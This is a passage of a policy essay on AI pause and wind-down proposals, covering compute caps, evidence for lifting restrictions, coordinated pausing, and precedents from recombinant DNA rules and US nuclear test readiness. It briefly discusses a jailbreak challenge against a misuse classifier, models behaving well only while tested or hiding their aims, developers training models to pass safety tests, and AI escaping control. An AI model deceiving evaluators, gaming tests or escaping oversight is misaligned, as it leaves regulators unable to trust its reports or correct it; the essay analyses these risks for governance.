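An earlier and more famous proposal had a fixed length. In March 2023, an open letter asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* says the central hope was that the competing companies would use the time to coordinate on how to proceed more safely. The companies did not pause, and the debate turned to when a pause should begin and what should end it.

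Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, an overview of the debate, describes a "surgical pause" that would start just before AI becomes dangerous, because alignment researchers learn more from advanced models. The pause would last slightly less than the lead over the nearest rival. If China were two years behind, the West could stop for just under two years. The difficulty is that nobody may know how close the danger is or how large the lead is.

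Advocates of a conditional pause wanted to let developers continue until a model reached a set level of risk in standard evaluations. For example, a company might have to stop once its model could complete, with 80% reliability, 80% of the subtasks involved in copying itself and running on its own. The company could resume only after showing that the associated risks would not arise.

They gave several reasons to prefer this to an immediate ban on anything stronger than GPT-4. Researchers would have more capable models to study when the pause came. By then, clearer evidence of danger would also have made governments more willing to pause, and probably for longer. The rule would meet less opposition, because companies would not have to stop anything they were already doing. They conceded that an immediate ban would be simpler to explain, harder to game and less likely to come too late. The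 Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* presents a similar proposal from 2025, under which AI development would pause when government safety institutes judged the risk unacceptable.

Scher and colleagues reject waiting because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and a test of a finished model comes after the training that their treaty is meant to prevent. *AI pause the case for ASAP* also disputes the usual reasons for delay, including the idea that the world can pause for only a few months and should save them for later. An advocate of the conditional pause can answer by setting the trigger well below the dangerous level, which works if models improve gradually from one test to the next but fails if a single training run jumps past both the trigger and the dangerous level.

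Others considered a pause with no end. Critics feared that it would eventually require a global police state, because better chips and algorithms would bring dangerous training within reach of ordinary computers. By Scher and colleagues' figures, if compute needs fell threefold a year, the smallest chip cluster that inspectors have to watch would shrink from sixteen H100s to under two after two years and less than one after three. They propose restricting research on algorithms and chips as well, an idea that also came up in the 2023 debate.

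The conditional pause would start later than the halt that Scher and colleagues want, but both would end on evidence that it is safe to continue. Both therefore depend on someone being able to measure safety.

### Three ways to measure safety

Finke considers three kinds of technical evidence that could serve as relaxation conditions, and warns that none would be enough on its own.

The most demanding standard is mathematical proof. Finke's example is a 2023 research agenda by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro. Researchers would first use interpretability techniques, which examine a model's inner workings, to extract the algorithms the model has learned. They would then express these as code with a proof that it meets stated safety requirements. Such a proof might rule out harmful output or cap its probability. A condition for relaxing restrictions could require proofs for systems that offer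 a significant share of the economic benefits of unrestricted AI, so that developers could not satisfy it with a toy system.

A computer can check a proof line by line, so the hard part is deciding what to prove. A programmer can state exactly what it means for a trading program to stay within its budget, but no one has a comparable definition of "does not help anyone build a weapon" or "does not take control away from people", and a proof covers only what the definition covers. Even if AI systems wrote all the proofs, people would still have to settle the definitions. Finke observes that many people in AI development consider provably safe AI intractable. If they are right, PauseAI's strictest wording amounts to a permanent ban.

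Resistance to attack is easier to test. Finke describes an experiment from a 2025 paper, *Constitutional Classifiers*, on a system designed to resist attempts to extract harmful content. The researchers gave testers strong incentives and a fixed amount of time to find an input that would defeat it. Over about 3,000 combined hours, no tester got harmful output on all ten test cases, though testers often succeeded on some. The researchers then opened a challenge to the public, and several people beat every test case within five days.

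A regulator who saw only the first result might have relaxed a restriction and regretted it within a week. Even a perfect test result would not rule out frequent failures. Suppose that successful attacks occur at random at a steady rate, and that testers find none in 3,000 hours. If the rate were one per 1,000 hours, the chance of finding none would be e⁻³, or about 5%, so the regulator could be 95% confident only that the rate was lower than that. If members of the public then spent 10,000 hours a week attacking the system, as many as ten attacks a week might succeed. Attackers also share what they learn, so one success can lead to many more.

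Longer tests and permanent public challenges would reduce the uncertainty and could make this a usable condition for relaxing restrictions meant to prevent misuse. They would reveal much less about whether a system might pursue goals of its own, because a model could refuse every request for weapon instructions and still work against its developer.

A full explanation of a model's outputs would address that danger more directly. Chris Olah and other interpretability researchers try to break a model's computation into "features", the distinct concepts the model uses to produce an answer. If researchers could list every feature, establish when each one arises and show that together the features account for the outputs, they could look for signs of deception or hidden goals. One condition for relaxing restrictions might then be that researchers can completely explain a highly capable model's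 outputs in this way.

Finke notes that there is no agreed way to turn this into a test. The word "completely" causes most of the difficulty. Suppose the known features accounted for 99% of a model's behaviour on a large sample of text. The other 1% might be noise, or it might include the model's behaviour in the rare situation that matters most. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can sometimes identify and activate individual features, but consider the deeper workings of today's models effectively opaque.

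### Whether this amounts to a permanent ban

The main objection to holding restrictions until safety has been shown is that they would become a permanent ban if nobody could show that AI is safe. The world would then never get the benefits of advanced AI, even if the technology could have been safe. PauseAI acknowledges that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who was among the first to warn about AI, has worried that people might one day become too afraid of it.

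Supporters disagree about how to answer this objection. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the Statement on Superintelligence, told the Future of Life Institute that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He considers it a demand for adequate safety measures on a technology that its own developers think could cause human extinction. PauseAI (2024) accepts the objection's conclusion. It says that the alignment problem may be unsolvable, and that in that case nobody should ever train such systems.

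PauseAI's answer is persuasive if the condition goes unmet because the systems are dangerous, but much weaker if it goes unmet because nobody knows how to measure safety. The ban would then continue whether or not the systems were safe. Given the state of the three tests, this second case is a serious possibility.

Scher and colleagues argue instead that governments should prepare for a long halt because nobody knows how hard alignment will be. They grant that five years might reduce the risk substantially, and they note that leaders could still choose a shorter halt if they came to think it acceptable. Under the paper's voting rules, though, the American and Chinese governments would both have to agree. Scher and colleagues also doubt that AI systems could shorten the wait by doing the alignment research, since early systems might not be capable enough and more capable ones might be too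 dangerous to trust with it.

It is also unclear how low the risk would have to fall. Scher and colleagues reject a 10% chance of extinction, noting that other industries take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. That suggests a tolerable level below one in a thousand. None of the three tests could establish that the risk from AI as a whole was that low, so experts would have to judge whether it was.

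The position becomes more workable if the evidence required depends on the size of the relaxation. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations. Raising the cap from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ would therefore allow training at a scale where developers have some experience, although newer algorithms would make the resulting models more capable than the old ones. No such experience exists above the largest completed run, so a regulator would have to rely on tests of smaller models or let someone build a larger one under supervision.

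## The case for lifting restrictions in steps that can be reversed

The main argument for lifting AI restrictions in steps is that loosening one slightly can teach a regulator things that nobody can learn while it is fully in force. Each step produces evidence about the next, and if a step is a mistake, the damage should be small and the regulator can reverse it. The method suits harms that appear soon and often, but a few months without harm are almost no evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe. In the closest historical precedent, the American rules on recombinant DNA, regulators loosened restrictions repeatedly and no harm followed, so nobody found out whether they could have reversed a step.

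### Why small steps

While a compute cap holds, a regulator has to guess how models above it would behave. Raising the cap threefold gives testers a model slightly beyond the ones they know. They can check their predictions of its behaviour and learn how far to trust their predictions about the next model.

A small step limits the damage from a wrong guess only if danger grows gradually with computing power. In *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Alaga and Schuett note that new abilities can emerge unpredictably as developers scale up their models, though they acknowledge that other researchers doubt this. If a dangerous ability appears somewhere between 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵ operations, a threefold step across that range reaches it just as a hundredfold step would. The smaller step still has some value, because the resulting model probably won't be far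 past the point where the ability appears.

### Designing a step

Larger steps are more informative but more dangerous. If a regulator raised a cap by only 10%, the new models might differ so little from the old ones that nobody would learn anything. Smaller steps also mean more steps, each with its own waiting time. Raising a cap a hundredfold takes two tenfold steps, five threefold steps or seven doublings, with the last step cut short where necessary.

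It also helps to change one thing at a time. If a regulator raises the compute cap in the same week that it lets companies relax their misuse filters, and cyberattacks then increase, the regulator won't know which change to undo. Regulators should also allow access to a model on a company's own servers well before they allow the company to publish the model's weights, since the company can withdraw server access but not published weights.

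The regulator then needs triggers for deciding when to advance, hold or retreat. Under a cautious design, it would hold by default, advance only if every condition for advancing is met, and retreat if any one of several alarms goes off. The conditions for advancing should include a minimum amount of experience with models above the old cap, because six months without an incident are no evidence about the new cap if no company has trained such a model.

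Incident counts are an obvious trigger, but people can manipulate them. Finke warns that someone who wants to keep an agreement in force could cause AI incidents on purpose, and companies have a reason not to disclose theirs. Results from outside testers are harder for either side to manipulate, so a regulator would probably want both kinds of evidence.

The count also varies by chance, which is why a two-threshold rule is useful. According to Finke, one public database recorded 370 AI-related incidents in 2025, or about 31 a month. If incidents happened independently at that steady rate, most months would have between 20 and 42 of them. A regulator who imposed a restriction whenever the monthly count rose above 31, and lifted it whenever the count fell below, would reverse course in about half of all months even though the underlying rate had not changed. If the regulator imposed the restriction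 above 45 and lifted it below 20, it would hardly ever react to chance. The drawback is that the same level of danger can go with opposite policies. At 31 incidents a month, the restriction could be in force or lifted, depending on whether the count had more recently risen above 45 or fallen below 20.

Alaga and Schuett apply a similar idea to individual models. Work pauses when a model crosses a "danger threshold" and resumes only when the model reaches a "safety threshold", which they suggest setting higher. The model might have to pass harder and more varied tests than the ones it failed. This makes sense even without random variation, because a developer that knows which test its model failed can train the model to pass that test without making it much safer.

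Finally, the return to earlier restrictions can take the form of a snapback, like the one for UN sanctions in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. For a compute cap, the drafters have to decide which earlier cap to restore and what happens to the models that developers trained in the meantime. Restoring the old cap stops new training runs, but the models that caused the alarm still exist. A snapback that also obliges companies to take those models out of use would be much more effective, though it would cost the companies much more.

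### An invented example: a cap raised in three steps

Suppose a regulator starts from a cap of 10²⁴ operations and plans to triple it three times. It assumes that any serious harm from a new model would take six weeks to appear, that its staff would need two weeks to detect the harm and trace it to the model, and that its board would need two more to decide what to do. The regulator must then wait at least 6 + 2 + 2 = 10 weeks after a new model arrives before it raises the cap again. If reimposing the old limits takes another four weeks, the public is exposed to a harmful model for 14 weeks.

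Reimposing restrictions takes four weeks, which lengthens the exposure to 14 weeks. Standing orders that took effect within a week would cut it to 11. The delay does not lengthen the interval between steps, because by week 10 the board already knows that it should not take the next step.

The clock should start when people begin using the first model trained under the new cap, rather than on the day the cap rises. If training takes 12 weeks, a regulator who counted from the day of the rise would take its second step before anyone had finished a model under the first. With the later start, the schedule looks like this:

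| Step | New cap (operations) | Cap rises | First new model in use | Earliest next decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | week 0 | week 12 | week 22 |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | week 22 | week 34 | week 44 |
| 3 | 27 × 10²⁴ | week 44 | week 56 | week 66 |

The whole process takes about 15 months. A regulator that waited only six weeks after each new model arrived would raise the cap again in week 18, but would not decide that the first step had been a mistake until week 22. By then developers could be a third of the way through training models at the second level.

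All of this assumes that harm takes six weeks to appear, the figure a regulator is least likely to know. If harm took 26 weeks to appear, the interval would have to be 30 weeks and the exposure would be 34 weeks. A regulator following the table would decide to reverse the first step in week 42, twenty weeks after taking the second and two weeks before the third. Basing the interval on the slowest plausible harm is therefore safer, but it makes the process much longer. Some harms, such as a hidden flaw that a model inserts into widely used software, might not appear for years.

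The interval should also allow for models that do damage before release. A developer may use a new model internally for weeks, and someone may steal it. Testing during training would catch some of these dangers before the public is exposed.

Finke uses a similar method to decide how much notice a country should give before leaving an AI agreement. He imagines a country outside the agreement that has obtained enough chips to match the leaders and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest such construction to date took about four months, so he recommends four months' notice, which would let the members react before losing their lead. If construction gets faster, the notice period should change, and so should an observation interval if AI systems start to cause harm more quickly.

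### The overhang

While a compute cap is in force, companies can still buy chips and researchers keep having ideas. When the cap ends, companies can use the accumulated chips and ideas all at once. This build-up is often called an overhang. Alaga and Schuett describe how developers who can train only small models during a pause might improve their techniques, then combine them with far more computing power when the pause ends. AI could then improve so suddenly that regulators are caught off guard. If such a jump were unavoidable, it would be a reason not to impose a cap at all.

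Raising the cap in steps works well against the part of the problem that comes from chips. Even a company with enough chips for a training run a hundred times larger than the cap cannot exceed three times the cap at the first step. Testers see models at each size along the way, which a single expiry date would not ensure.

The overhang can last a long time, though. The cap in the invented example triples every 22 weeks, which is about thirteenfold a year. Suppose companies could already afford a run a hundred times larger than the cap, and the largest run they could afford grew fivefold a year. If the regulator kept raising the cap at the same pace after the third step, the cap would take more than four and a half years to catch up. Throughout that time, companies would have a strong financial reason to press for faster steps.

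Raising the cap in steps works less well against the build-up of ideas. Developers can use many improvements in models below the cap, where testers can study the effects, although better algorithms also gradually weaken the cap. Improvements that only work, or work much better, in larger models accumulate. Several years' worth could take effect together when the cap first rises, so the first step should probably be the smallest and be followed by the longest interval. Alaga and Schuett recommend designing a pause so that it also slows research on AI capabilities. That would shrink this part of the overhang, but it requires the limits on research that are hardest to justify and enforce.

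### How much a quiet period proves

Suppose a regulator eases restrictions by one step, waits ten weeks and sees no serious incident. Statisticians can interpret this record with a formula called the rule of three. If *n* trials pass without an incident, one can be 95% confident that the chance of an incident per trial is below about 3/*n*.

If each trial independently has a chance *p* of an incident, the chance of no incidents in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small *p*, this is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ, which is about 5% when *p* is 3/*n*. So after a hundred weeks without an incident, the weekly chance is probably below 3%. After only ten weeks, 3/*n* gives a limit of 30% (the exact figure is 26%), which is too high to be reassuring.

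Suppose that a new kind of model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe each week. That adds up to about 5% a year, which most people would consider intolerable. The first ten weeks after its release would still pass without a catastrophe 99% of the time. If a regulator initially thought the model was equally likely to be this dangerous or perfectly safe, ten weeks without a catastrophe should lower its estimate of the probability that the model is dangerous from 50% to about 49.7%. To be 95% confident that the weekly chance was below one in a thousand, the regulator would need to see 3,000 weeks without a catastrophe, or nearly 58 years.

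For some harms, it helps to count something more frequent than weeks, such as tasks. If a model completes a million tasks without a serious error, the chance of a serious error on any one task is probably below three in a million. But this estimate holds only if the tasks are independent and resemble future ones. They don't resemble future ones if the model behaves well only while people are testing it, or if an attacker is waiting for a more capable model. Each step also introduces new models, so the count should at least partly restart. Finke therefore treats an absence of incidents under a cap as only weak evidence that lifting it would be safe.

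Near misses are more useful. If every catastrophe of this kind came with a hundred visible near misses, the same dangerous model would produce a near miss about every ten weeks, and the regulator would have a 63% chance of seeing at least one within its interval. The case for steps depends heavily on whether small failures come before large ones. They probably do for ordinary misuse, but a model deliberately hiding its aims might give no warning.

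### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett's paper sets out a scheme in which a dangerous test result at one company stops similar work at all of them. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or developing biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops building and releasing similar models and publishing related research.
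3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause the same kinds of work.
4. The first developer isolates the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards, while the others improve their own where necessary.
5. The developers resume once they have reached the safety threshold.

During a pause, developers would also restrict access to similar models already in use. They can't do this once a model's weights are published, so Alaga and Schuett want participants to keep the weights of their most advanced models private.

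The scheme has four versions, which differ mainly in who enforces the pause and who ends it. In the voluntary version, which is the easiest to start, public pressure is the only enforcement and each company decides for itself when to resume. In the second, the companies sign a contract and decide together, which might break antitrust law. In the third, they all hire the same auditor and agree not to resume without its permission. In the fourth, the law requires pauses and a regulator decides when they end. Alaga and Schuett like the voluntary version least. They find the shared auditor particularly promising and think that legal requirements should eventually follow.

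Companies could abuse any of these. Alaga and Schuett worry that a leading company might dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its rivals, and that a trailing one might do so to catch up. Developers might also train models to pass the tests without making them safe. Developers whose models did not fail will usually want to resume first. In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% agreed that AI companies should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but this does not settle how dangerous is sufficient, and Alaga and Schuett do not propose thresholds. They also acknowledge that there is no empirical evidence yet for the scheme's benefits.

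In a staged wind-down, coordinated pausing would mainly be useful as a way to bring restrictions back. It applies "whenever, and each time" a model fails a test, so a company that has resumed may have to stop again. Alaga and Schuett suggest that a developer might release a repaired model in stages, but they do not limit how much larger the next model may be or say how long to wait before training it. A rising compute cap would set both limits, and a failed test at any company could be one trigger for lowering it.

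### The recombinant DNA precedent

Scientists have already paused work on another technology, recombinant DNA, then resumed it and relaxed the restrictions in steps. The technique, which dates from 1972, transfers genes from one species into the cells of another, typically bacteria, which then copy them. Some researchers using it soon feared that they might accidentally create a dangerous germ, for instance by putting genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut.

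In July 1974, a committee led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have joined DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself. The committee asked scientists only to think carefully before doing other experiments with animal DNA. The moratorium was voluntary and had no end date, but was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to keep the molecules from spreading. The committee also called for an international conference early the next year. Support was broad. The *Asilomar Case Summary* reports that one company selling the necessary enzymes enclosed a notice that buyers must not use them for the postponed experiments, and that Britain's Medical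 Research Council essentially banned those experiments.

About 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They faced a problem that AI regulators also face. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) points out that the answers would ultimately have to come from the experiments that seemed too hazardous to allow. Some participants hesitated to call any experiment hazardous in case the moratorium became a permanent ban. Berg later recalled that the debate turned when someone suggested estimating the risk of each type of experiment and matching the precautions to it. This gave participants an alternative to either stopping all the work or letting it all go ahead. On the last morning, they voted overwhelmingly that work should proceed with safeguards and that "the pause is over", though they agreed that some experiments should still not go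 ahead. The next day, a new committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, adopted their statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

The first change after the reopening was to tighten the restrictions. NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976, and a federal notice, *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*, acknowledges that the Asilomar recommendations would have allowed work under less strict conditions. The guidelines prohibited some experiments and assigned the rest to four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory, to P4, where scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. Many experiments also had to use bacteria that could barely survive outside the laboratory. The rules bound only researchers with NIH money at first, but other federal agencies adopted them and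 most companies chose to comply.

Loosening the rules then took two and a half years. Donald Fredrickson, then director of NIH, wrote in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that they clearly needed revision within six months. NIH had promised frequent revisions but set out no procedure for making them, so opponents of the research could fight over the process, and the rules stayed "practically frozen". He also regretted that the molecular biologists who drafted the rules had not consulted experts on infection. Those experts could have explained how unlikely it was that K-12, the weakened strain of *E. coli* most laboratories used, would cause an epidemic.

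NIH consulted experts in June 1977, at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts. They agreed that the K-12 strain of E. coli was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not make it dangerous. A second workshop, in Ascot, England, in January 1978, concluded that copying a virus's DNA in bacteria was no riskier than handling the virus itself, and often less so. By about that time, scientists had used the technique in more than 250 investigations and seen no sign of harm. By the rule of three, that record alone could show only that the chance of a visible accident was probably below about 1.2% per investigation. The experts' knowledge of how the bacteria behave was much stronger evidence.

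Researchers also ran experiments to measure the danger directly. The European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO) planned one in which scientists put DNA from polyoma, a mouse virus, into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, a historical study, finds that EMBO wanted the experiment partly to reduce regulation. Opponents sued to block a risk study by two NIH scientists, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, but a court ruled for the government in March 1978. Critics also accuse the American planners of choosing tests that were likely to come out well. A Grist article hostile to the researchers quotes one of them at a meeting calling the choice "molecular politics, not molecular biology" and reports that some test animals developed tumours anyway. Testing weakened bacteria matched what most laboratories were doing, but it was an easier test than one with a known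 pathogen. Another participant at the meeting thought testing a pathogen made more scientific sense.

These experiments cannot have been the main reason for the first relaxation. NIH completed its plan for a programme of risk studies only in September 1979, nine months after it had loosened the rules, and EMBO's committee discussed the results of its own experiment in February 1980. The successive relaxations, as Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, and Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, describe them, were these:

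| Date | Main changes |
| --- | --- |
| December 1978 | Lower containment for most experiments, exemption of those thought least hazardous, and a procedure for further changes |
| January 1980 | Lower containment for many experiments with K-12, which about 80% of studies used; many researchers had to notify only a local committee |
| November 1980 | Lower containment for work with more kinds of host cell |
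| July 1981 | Exemption of research with K-12 and a few other hosts |
| April 1982 | Simpler rules, still mandatory for institutions with NIH funding |

The gaps between these revisions ranged from seven to thirteen months, and NIH made smaller changes about every three months. Under the new procedure, anyone could propose a change. NIH published the proposal at least thirty days before its advisory committee debated it in public, and an official then made the final decision. The committee did not accept every proposal to loosen the rules. In 1981, David Baltimore, who had helped to organise Asilomar, and another scientist proposed making the guidelines voluntary. A working group rejected the idea, and in February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept the guidelines mandatory.

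Competition from Europe, as well as evidence, contributed to the relaxations. By late 1977, French authorities had approved an experiment with virus DNA in a P3 laboratory, although US rules would have required the stricter P4. That December, EMBO's representative presented the European case for looser rules at an NIH hearing, and American newspapers reported that Europeans were already doing research still barred in the United States. A country that lifts AI restrictions in steps would face the same pressure if a rival moved faster.

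Reinstatement was a real possibility in the early years, but it would have come from outside NIH. In 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to P3 and P4 research at Harvard and MIT. A review board of local residents with no prior knowledge of the subject heard more than 75 hours of testimony. The council let the work resume in February 1977 under rules that Time's *Doomsday* described as only slightly stricter than the national ones. That year an environmental group, Friends of the Earth, sued to stop all recombinant DNA research, and members of Congress introduced bills that included a total moratorium pending a risk assessment. None of the bills reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

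After 1978, anyone could propose a return to the old restrictions, but nobody seems to have planned for one. Fredrickson wrote that the new rules allowed for their own "eventual elimination". The rules also suggested that people who wanted special precautions should have to justify them. Neither Johnson nor Talbot describes any trigger for tightening the rules again, and every major revision they list loosened them. In 1983, after scientists had made millions of recombinant DNA clones in thousands of laboratories, Talbot wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated an actual hazard.

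The precedent therefore supports part of the case for steps. Grading the risks allowed research to resume without abandoning all control, and a regular procedure for revision worked far better than the fixed rules of 1976. But laboratories kept using the same weakened bacterium, so they accumulated experience with it, whereas each rise in a compute cap would bring new and more capable models. The original danger also appears to have been small, in which case almost any schedule would have worked. If a hazard had emerged in 1981, NIH still had a committee that met regularly and understood the subject, and it could have withheld money from laboratories that ignored new limits. It had no such power over private companies, which were following the guidelines voluntarily.

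## The case for keeping powers, equipment and expertise in reserve

NIH kept the ability to tighten its DNA rules after relaxing them partly through luck. Advocates of permanent readiness want AI regulators to keep that ability on purpose. They argue that some legal powers, equipment and trained people should remain after every restriction has ended, because the danger may return. But unused capacity decays. US policy since 1993 has required the country to stay ready to conduct a nuclear test, yet auditors have twice found serious gaps in its staff and equipment. The skills that lasted were mostly ones that people used for other work. However, a monitoring system in daily use is also easier to abuse than one in storage.

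### Why keep anything in reserve

Without preparation, reimposing a restriction could take longer than training a dangerous model. A government that wants to restore a compute cap first has to find the chips. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty allows 120 days just to bring the larger chip clusters under monitoring, while the main phase of training can take only weeks. A developer could start a run after the government's decision and finish it before inspectors arrived. In the invented example of a cap raised in three steps, a 120-day delay in restoring the old limits would lengthen the public's exposure to a harmful model from 14 weeks to about 27.

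Barnett also argues for starting early because nobody knows where the points of no return lie. A government might learn too late that too many untracked chips exist or that a model can automate AI research. He thinks his recommendations would cost relatively little today, and they would not halt any AI development. He also points out that slowing or steering AI takes largely the same equipment as stopping it. A government could therefore want the equipment even if it never expects to order a halt.

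A reserve would also make the other three positions safer. A sunset clause does less harm if the legislature can quickly reverse a mistaken lapse, and a snapback achieves little if nobody can enforce the old cap. But a reserve that exists mainly on paper could be worse than none, because officials who wrongly believe they can restore a cap in a week will lift it more readily than if they knew it would take four months.

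### What the reserve would contain

An authority needs legal power before it can give an order. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed modelling AI regulation on the US agency that certifies aircraft. Outside testers would examine every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If a model failed, the government could block or reverse its release. Amodei thinks tougher measures may become necessary, perhaps soon, and wants today's rules to lay the foundations for a faster response.

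*Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), published alongside the essay, would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Violators could face fines, a ban on releasing further models until they correct the violation and, in extreme cases, limits on the use of models already released. Those limits would work reasonably well for a model on the company's own servers, but they could not recall published weights. None of the remedies would stop a training run. The rules would also miss a small company that trained a dangerous model cheaply, although the framework suggests adding a threshold based on capabilities later.

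US law is far from this. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported that Anthropic's proposals went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, and predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance. OpenAI had published a rival plan eight days earlier. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the evaluator in that plan could not block a release, and most of what the regime needs to function does not exist yet. State laws are weaker still. A Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) finds no such duty in the newer bills from California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. When the federal government wanted to restrict two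 Anthropic models that June, it had to rely on export controls.

Most of Barnett's recommendations concern equipment and information. Governments would keep a register of AI chips at home and abroad, and pursue smugglers. New chips would carry a device that proves their location, and would not work without it. Governments would discourage direct sales to small buyers, who could rent computing power over the internet instead, so that most chips stay in a few large data centres. They would restrict exports of chip-making machines to limit the number of factories inspectors would have to watch.

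The reserve would also need devices that can distinguish training from ordinary use. These are still mostly prototypes, and Barnett wants versions that can withstand tampering by a state. If rival governments don't trust the devices, they may have to switch chips off and let each other's inspectors confirm it, which would also shut down the harmless AI services running on those chips.

The people in the reserve would be evaluators and inspectors. Barnett would require developers to report their models' capabilities, safety incidents and chip holdings, and suggests resident inspectors like those the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at American nuclear power plants. By mid-2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already had agreements with five leading companies to test models before release, CSIS reports, though the federal framework for this is voluntary. Barnett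 would add regular exchanges with China on where the large data centres are and what each side's models can do. Those contacts would be hard to set up in the middle of a crisis.

Rehearsals get less attention. Anthropic recommends live drills for biological emergencies, but says the corresponding work on AI systems that escape control is less mature. In a basic drill, the agency might order a developer to stop a particular training run on a day the developer did not choose, then time how long inspectors take to confirm that it has stopped. Lawyers could practise preparing the order and defending it before a judge.

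### Three decades of readiness for a nuclear test

The United States last exploded a nuclear weapon in September 1992. Congress then imposed a moratorium on underground tests, and in 1993 Bill Clinton ordered the Energy Department to remain able to conduct one within 24 to 36 months. Unlike a reserve kept for AI emergencies, this one exists to resume a dangerous activity rather than restrain one, but both raise the question of whether an organisation can preserve an ability it never uses.

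The department relied mainly on "stockpile stewardship", a programme that checks ageing warheads without exploding them. Its closest substitute for a test is the subcritical experiment, in which scientists working underground set off conventional explosives around plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The work requires large teams and very fast instruments, so it exercises many of the skills a real test would need. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) counts 34 such experiments since the moratorium began. The department also recruited a corps of retired testers and set up a mentoring scheme.

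When the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, the testers and their equipment were still in place. Ten years later, the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *National Nuclear Security Administration's Test Readiness Program* (2002) described the ability to test on time as "at risk". The Nevada test site and its contractors had lost nearly half of their experienced staff in five years, and the average age of those remaining was almost 53. The warehouses and yards held more than 30,000 pieces of diagnostic equipment, but the auditors judged most of the stored equipment obsolete. Several employees said their training could not replace the experience of a real test. The site also checked its readiness with a computer simulation, but this was based on how people worked in 1992, before new safety rules slowed many tasks.

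The decline in US readiness to test nuclear weapons was reversible. With new money from Congress, staff began in 2003 to replace expired components, restore instruments and update safety analyses. In July 2006 they carried out a subcritical experiment called Unicorn in a vertical arrangement, closer to that of a real test, and it exposed many previously unnoticed problems. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Test Readiness* (2011) concluded that by 2006, fourteen years after its last test, the country had regained a solid ability to conduct one within 24 months.

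Funding for test readiness peaked in 2006, and the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Audit of Test Readiness at the Nevada Test Site* (2009) found further deterioration. The main contractor needed to fill 183 important posts and had 122 qualified people, 30 of whom had never taken part in a test. Even with 46 of them assigned to more than one post, 34 posts stayed empty. The auditors blamed the budget, which had averaged $15.7 million a year when the programme needed an estimated $17.5 million. The gap was tiny by the standards of nuclear weapons spending, but Congress was not trying to close it. A congressional committee even praised the agency for requesting no dedicated readiness money for 2010. People who oppose an activity have little reason to pay for the ability to resume it, and AI companies and their allies in Congress may see as little reason to fund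 the ability to restrict AI.

Official estimates of readiness for a nuclear test then improved, although the equipment and preparations had not. The Department of Energy explained in 2011 that its analysts now assumed a test would follow a national emergency, the president would waive most of the relevant laws, and scientists would take fewer measurements. On those assumptions, a very simple test meant as a political signal might take only six to ten months, but a fully instrumented one would still take two to three years. An AI regulator that assesses its own readiness could also report improvement without being better prepared, which is a good reason to have outsiders run and time the drills.

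The official lead time for resuming US nuclear tests has hardly changed since 1993, but *America's Nuclear Test Readiness Posture*, written nearly thirty years after the last test, describes considerable uncertainty about how quickly, "or even if", testing could resume. In late 2025 Donald Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) discusses the confusion that followed. The Energy Department is the one that carries out such tests, and some people thought the order meant testing missiles rather than setting off nuclear explosions. If officials had rehearsed the order beforehand, they would at least have known which department to give it to.

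Much of the expected delay is legal. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2012 finding by the National Academies of Sciences that compliance with environmental, health and safety rules would affect the lead time more than the condition of the equipment would. Lawyers can do much of this kind of work in advance. For AI, that would mean drafting orders, settling which court hears a challenge and deciding what evidence the agency must present.

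### Know-how that nobody wrote down

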